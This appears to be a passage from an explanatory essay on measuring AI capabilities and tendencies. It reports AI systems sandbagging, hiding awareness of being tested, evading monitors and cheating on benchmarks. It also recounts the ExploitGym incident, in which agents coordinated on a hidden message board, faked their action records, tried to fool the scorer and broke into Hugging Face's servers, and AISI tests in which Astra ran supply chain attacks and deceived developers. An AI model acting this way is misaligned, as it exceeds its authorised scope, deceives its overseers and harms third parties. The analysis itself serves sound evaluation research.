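Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so the blue team still couldn't tell them apart. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to tell them apart. She can train every model on a demonstration and use the higher score, without knowing why the first one was lower.

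This result is the best evidence that evaluators can measure a competence without settling a model's aims, but both sandbagging models came from Llama-3.3-70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Training on a different task, where the model wasn't holding back, didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a built-in password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of their own goals.

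Evaluators also cannot rely on a newer model's reasoning to reveal sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Because OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, the result is not evidence that Astra tends to sandbag.

### Knowing that it's a test

To underperform only on tests, a model must be able to recognise them. O'Brien reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The model's not mentioning a test is therefore poor evidence that it was unaware of one. The gap doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, since it may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it.

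Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, was 27.7% at the high setting. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test much less often, in 9.6% of tasks, when OpenAI had it continue real coding tasks from OpenAI staff in a simulated workspace. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 2.8%.

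A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability than for tests of tendencies. A model that solves a hard problem has shown it can, whether or not it knew about the test, but a model may behave well only because it is being watched. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment, because the model showed so much of this awareness and testing lasted only three days.

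OpenAI tried to address this by looking only at the coding tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. On those tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The filter helps, but it can't remove cases where a model recognised a test and didn't mention it.

### Eleven hours or 270?

Successes on a test can be open to doubt, as well as failures. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

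GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or breaks the rules of a task to get a better result. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended enormously on what METR did with these runs:

| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
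|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and succeeds by cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the cheating runs are left out, the rate is 50%, based on only four runs. The model's 50% time horizon could therefore be below, above or exactly 16 hours, depending on how the cheating runs are counted.

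Each way of counting a cheating run depends on an assumption about the model's ability. Counting it as a failure is correct if the model would otherwise have failed, but the model may have cheated on a problem it could have solved. Counting it as a success measures how well the model can get a high score by any means. That competence is real and worrying, but it isn't the ability to complete, without cheating, programming work that would take a person 270 hours, or more than six working weeks.

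Leaving the runs out is closest to what Harding and Sharadin recommend and, like their recommendation, can hide failures on the hardest tasks. In METR's case, it left no runs for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR could see the difficulty without knowing GPT-5.6 Sol's overall aims. It did need to know what the model was trying to do in each run, and it could often tell that from the exploit. But it couldn't tell how the model would have done if it had worked on the problem as intended. To find out, someone would have to close the loopholes or change the instructions and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how much a model cheats, as the strict prompts in *ImpossibleBench* did for GPT-5.

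METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. This inability argument is reasonable, but it rests on the trend and on scores supplied by OpenAI, because METR's own test couldn't provide the upper limit. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

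### When the model can do it

Developers commit in advance to *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

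In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It hadn't yet shown that Astra had the ability, but it could no longer use the argument from inability, which requires positive grounds for thinking that a model can't do something. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first model at that level.

OpenAI couldn't assume that every success showed the skill being tested. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it remembered from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

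The strongest evidence came from experts who tested Astra on real software without hints. It broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, though that copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, was more cautious. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's results still stand, because a failure under one set of conditions doesn't disprove a success under another. Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI was right to judge cautiously.

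Once a model can do a harmful task, its developer needs a reason other than inability to call it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue next that safeguards prevent the model from causing a catastrophe (a *control* argument), and then that the model won't cause one even though it could (a *trustworthiness* argument). OpenAI uses both kinds of argument for Astra. It limits access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, monitors its reasoning and actions, and has trained it to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions.

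A control argument also depends on inability, in this case the model's inability to get past the safeguards. An evaluator can test this by telling the model to try. OpenAI did so and found that Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitoring, although a specialised monitor that saw everything Astra did caught nearly every attempt at sabotage. These evasions count against the control argument whatever Astra's aims are. OpenAI says that the main protection against misaligned behaviour has to be the model's alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer.

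Much of the safety claim therefore depends on how the model tends to behave. Protection against malicious users relies on its tendency to refuse. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult security problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

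That may be a great improvement, but METR had written in June that it could become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra is such a model, and OpenAI reports that its reasoning is also harder to monitor. In simulations, UK testers did see it attack targets outside its assigned task, but they couldn't tell how much it was influenced by suspecting that the targets were fake.

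Evidence that a model tends not to do something harmful gives less protection than evidence that it cannot, even if the model conceals nothing. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged none of Astra's actions at the highest severity level, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, this result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one in 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that did a million such tasks a day would act this way about 55 times a day.

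## What changes when an agent pursues a goal across many tasks?

The estimate of 55 incidents a day treats every task as independent, meaning that misbehaviour on one task doesn't make misbehaviour on the next more likely. That is reasonable for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but it can be badly wrong for an agent that works through a whole project.

Suppose the software company hands its coding agent the backlog for a month, instead of one bug at a time, along with a file for notes. On the second day, the agent wrongly notes that the tests for the payment code are out of date. After that, whenever a payment test fails, the agent reads its note and ignores the failure.

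When an agent pursues a goal across many tasks, its memory links them. Its actions can link them too, because a test that it deletes on Monday can't catch a mistake on Friday. The freedom to choose subtasks adds to this, since an agent that decides to rewrite shared code affects every program that uses it. A lasting goal also links the tasks. An agent whose goal all month is to make the tests pass has a reason to alter the program that runs them, and a single change can make every later bug easier to pass off as fixed.

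The false note causes related failures across many tasks even when the agent has no lasting goal, so a string of such failures doesn't show that an agent has an overall aim.

### A hundred tasks and one hidden condition

Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of failing each of 100 tasks. The first fails independently on each task. The second fails every task in the 1% of runs where some hidden condition holds, such as a false note in its memory, and succeeds at every task in the other runs.

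| | Random failures | One hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing a given task | 1% | 1% |
| Average failures in 100 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | Below one in ten million | 1% |

For the agent that fails at random, the last figure comes from adding up the chances of exactly ten failures, exactly eleven and so on:

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k} 0.01^k \, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

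An evaluator who gives the agents one task at a time, each in a new session, will find that both succeed 99% of the time. More of these tests will make the score more precise but won't tell the agents apart. For that, she has to give each agent all 100 tasks in a row and count the failures in each run. Even then, the agent with the hidden condition gets a perfect score in 99 runs out of 100, so it will probably look better after a single run. To have a 95% chance of seeing the condition, she needs about 300 runs, or 30,000 tasks. If the condition never occurs in her test environment, no number of runs will reveal it.

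The agent still fixes 99% of single bugs, but the company can't work out from that figure how likely a disastrous month is.

### One objective for fifteen hours

A goal can link an agent's tasks only if the agent can keep pursuing it. Recent models can pursue an assigned goal for many hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and told models to take administrative control of its research systems, without telling them how. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools.

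AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a real company. But taking over a network like this requires hours of connected actions, so the successes show that these models can work towards one assigned goal while choosing their own steps.

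Successful runs are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it goes wrong. It might pursue the wrong goal just as steadily, or it might not pursue any goal consistently.

### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same task many times and checking whether they made the same mistake. They split a model's error into two parts:

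$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

In the coding experiments, the target was to pass every unit test. Suppose a bug comes with ten tests and two agents each pass nine in every run. One always fails the seventh test. The other fails a different test each time, at random. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and averaging over the ten tests, gives:

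| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the seventh test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails a random test | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Besides the coding tasks, they used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about risky behaviour by advanced AI. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

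In all these settings, errors were less consistent on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer about hard questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

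This doesn't prove that thinking longer makes a model erratic, because an attempt that takes an odd turn early may end up both long and unusual. In fact, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but if anything less consistent errors on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to move toward sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it.

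Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that don't fit any stable goal. They expect these failures to be more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The agent that stops at nine

The agent that fails a random test might still have a consistent aim. Suppose it stops once nine of the ten tests pass, because its training rewarded quick work that was nearly right. Which test it leaves failing depends on the order in which it happened to work. If the target is ten passes, 90% of its error is variance, but if the target is to get nine passes and stop, it makes no error.

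Hägele and colleagues say that bias exists only relative to a target, so they chose tasks with clear targets. Their measure shows whether a model misses the evaluator's target in a consistent way, but not whether a different target would explain the misses. An agent with a hidden aim would presumably be pursuing a target that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

Consistent errors are ambiguous as well. The paper treats failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, but an agent may always fail the seventh test because it never learned how time zones work, which is a gap in competence. To distinguish this from a wrong aim, an evaluator would have to check whether the agent can pass the seventh test when nothing else is at stake.

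The researchers also set aside bias that comes from training that rewards something other than what the developer wanted. They believe their tasks had little of this. Where there is a lot of it, they worry that it would come to dominate, because a more capable model would get closer to the wrong objective it was trained on.

So the study is decent evidence that these 2025 models don't relentlessly pursue a wrong answer when they answer exam questions or fix bugs. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent does over days, when it can choose how to pursue its goal.

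### Drift

An agent may also gradually move from one goal to another, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in the hardest setting. As their context got longer, agents became more likely to continue patterns already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

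Evaluators may have little reason to be reassured when a model loses track of an assigned goal, because it might still pursue a hidden one. The assigned goal is in the instructions, and a few hundred pages of later text can crowd it out. A tendency that comes from training is in the model's weights, so it is present at every step. If an agent drifts, it may well drift towards its trained habits.

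Drift also limits what a short test can show. An agent that follows its instructions for an hour may not follow them on the third day, and by July 2026 OpenAI was running agents for days at a time.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task named one flaw in one program. The agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves a successful attack, and was explicitly told that no other method counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet.

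About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with help from Redwood Research. The agents all installed software through the same internal store, and one of them noticed it could leave messages there for others to read. Over the next five days, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

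Many of the agents were given tasks they couldn't complete because the named flaw didn't allow an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This resembles the hidden condition in the two-agent example. An evaluator who looked only at the solvable tasks would have seen far less of the behaviour, and an average over all the tasks wouldn't have shown which tasks it came from.

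The agents also influenced one another, which made their failures even less independent. When one agent confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on the company. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

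In some ways, the group of agents on the board was more coherent than its members. Hägele and colleagues pointed out that averaging several answers reduces variance. If 90% of a model's error is variance, averaging nine answers reduces its total error to a fifth. They thought an agent acting in the world could rarely do this, because it can't undo its actions. The agents on the board found other ways to correct mistakes. When one predicted the next wave of computer resets from very little data, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so the project continued under a new owner.

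### What were they after?

METR concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Early accounts instead described them as looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

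Its best evidence is that the agents already knew how to generate the correct flag for any task, having worked this out within hours of setting up the board. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Many were also sure that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They thought they needed a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

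The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. An observer who knew the agents' exact goal and how the scoring worked would have predicted an uneventful week. As in Bellot and colleagues' example of the two treatments, predicting the behavior required knowing the agents' beliefs as well as their goal.

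METR also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It had AI analysts label the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
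| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. The table is best read as a rough summary of what the agents wrote.

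The agents' written reasoning is probably a fair guide to what they were doing. They put great effort into faking the record of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, which openly discussed the cheating.

The accounts largely agree on the agents' overall aim. Whether an agent was seeking answers or trying to fool the scorer, it was trying to pass the evaluation. That aim started from an assigned goal and explains most of what the agents did over several days and many different subtasks, so there is no need to assume that the model wanted power or disliked Hugging Face.

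A passing grade doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, though. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would almost certainly make their own task fail. One ended its run early for such an experiment, with a very large budget left, after others had urged it to make the sacrifice. It reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero already. Another agent invented a risky way to spy on the scorer, but removed it from its own run just before submitting because the danger to its own task seemed too great. An evaluator could say that the willing agents had drifted from their own task to the group's. She could also say that they were following a habit of cooperation, since OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool.

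The agents also kept some scruples. When one proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email wasn't sent. Yet many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Across all the transcripts, METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

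OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned reward by exploiting their environment, for instance by copying a hidden program they were supposed to recreate. This became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. Rewarding such exploits is the kind of bias that Hägele and colleagues had set aside, in which training rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI also reports that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board, which fits the finding that longer runs produce less consistent errors. Different agents tried very different ways to cheat, but they were all after the same passing grade.

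The incident does not show how the model behaves in every setting. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

### How often agents leave their task

In September 2026, AISI published rates for one kind of out-of-scope action. It gave models security work inside a simulation and recorded whether they carried out a *supply chain attack*, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked them to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs with a completed attack:

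| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Some of these attacks took sustained effort. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as permission, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

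A count of completed attacks mixes ability with tendency. If a model tries in a quarter of its runs and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, it completes an attack in about 6% of runs. A more skilled model with the same tendency could reach 25% if every attempt succeeded. AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. To separate ability from tendency, an evaluator would also need to count attempts, including weak ones.

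OpenAI had ranked the two models the other way, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI also found that Astra took fewer unauthorised actions when browsing and doing office work. Astra therefore looks about half as likely as Sol to misbehave in the coding simulation, but more than four times as likely in the other test.

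Both results could be right. OpenAI's tasks were everyday coding work, where an agent seldom has much to gain by leaving its task. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and drew on past incidents to design its simulation, so its test was much more likely to provoke the behaviour. AISI also warns that models may act differently when they notice signs of a simulation. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a company that wants Astra to tidy up its code, and AISI's to one that plans to give it a long security project.

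Unclear instructions can contribute too. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't specify how the agents could use their live internet connection. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI believes such behaviour arose because the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. If so, the persistence that makes an agent good at long tasks also makes it more likely to go beyond their limits.

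### Cutting the links

One response is to build systems that keep tasks separate, so that test results on single tasks are more informative. The separation has to cover every place where an agent can leave information. OpenAI had intended a similar separation for ExploitGym, where each agent had one task and its own sandbox. But all the agents shared a software store, where they could read what other agents wrote.

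The most direct approach is to give the agent a fresh memory for each task. If the hidden condition is a false note, wiping the notes after every bug turns the linked agent into the one that fails at random. It still fails once in 100 tasks on average, and a month with ten failures becomes almost impossible, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 1% to 63%. Wiping the notes is therefore better for a company that can easily repair a single bad fix, but worse if one failure would be a catastrophe.

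Wiping an agent's memory also erases what it has learned about the project, so it has to reread the same code after each wipe. And wiping can't remove what training has put into the weights. On 6 July, two days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI had replaced the software store, which erased an earlier board. The agents soon had new boards. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and that training had sometimes reinforced improvised communication of this kind.

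A developer can also limit how long an agent works. Participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, so allowing less would probably have kept more agents out of it. But a limit of 15 hours would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's network. When agents are stuck on broken tasks, letting them stop and report the problem may sacrifice less useful work. That option greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, though it helped much less with another model.

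Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources, rather than a single agent with long-range goals. One service might design a part, another might test the design, and people would decide what to build. An evaluator could then test each service on its own job without needing a view about the collection's overall aims.

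A person or program then has to divide up the work and pass results from one service to the next, which requires knowing roughly what the steps are in advance. AISI's agents succeeded partly by combining what they learned in different parts of the network, which isolated services couldn't do unless someone passed the findings between them. A company in a hurry will be tempted to give the coordination to an agent too, and that agent would then hold the goal and the memory and choose the subtasks.

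The alternative is to accept that the tasks are linked and test whole runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, the 300 runs needed to catch a condition that occurs in one run in a hundred would cost about $50,000. Reading the transcripts is harder. METR and its AI analysts spent six days and around $400,000 in computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts, and still couldn't check much of the analysis by hand.

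Narrow tasks can also become connected without anyone planning it. Every agent on the message board had started with a narrow task. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinator. That coordinator, like many of the other agents, had started with one impossible task.
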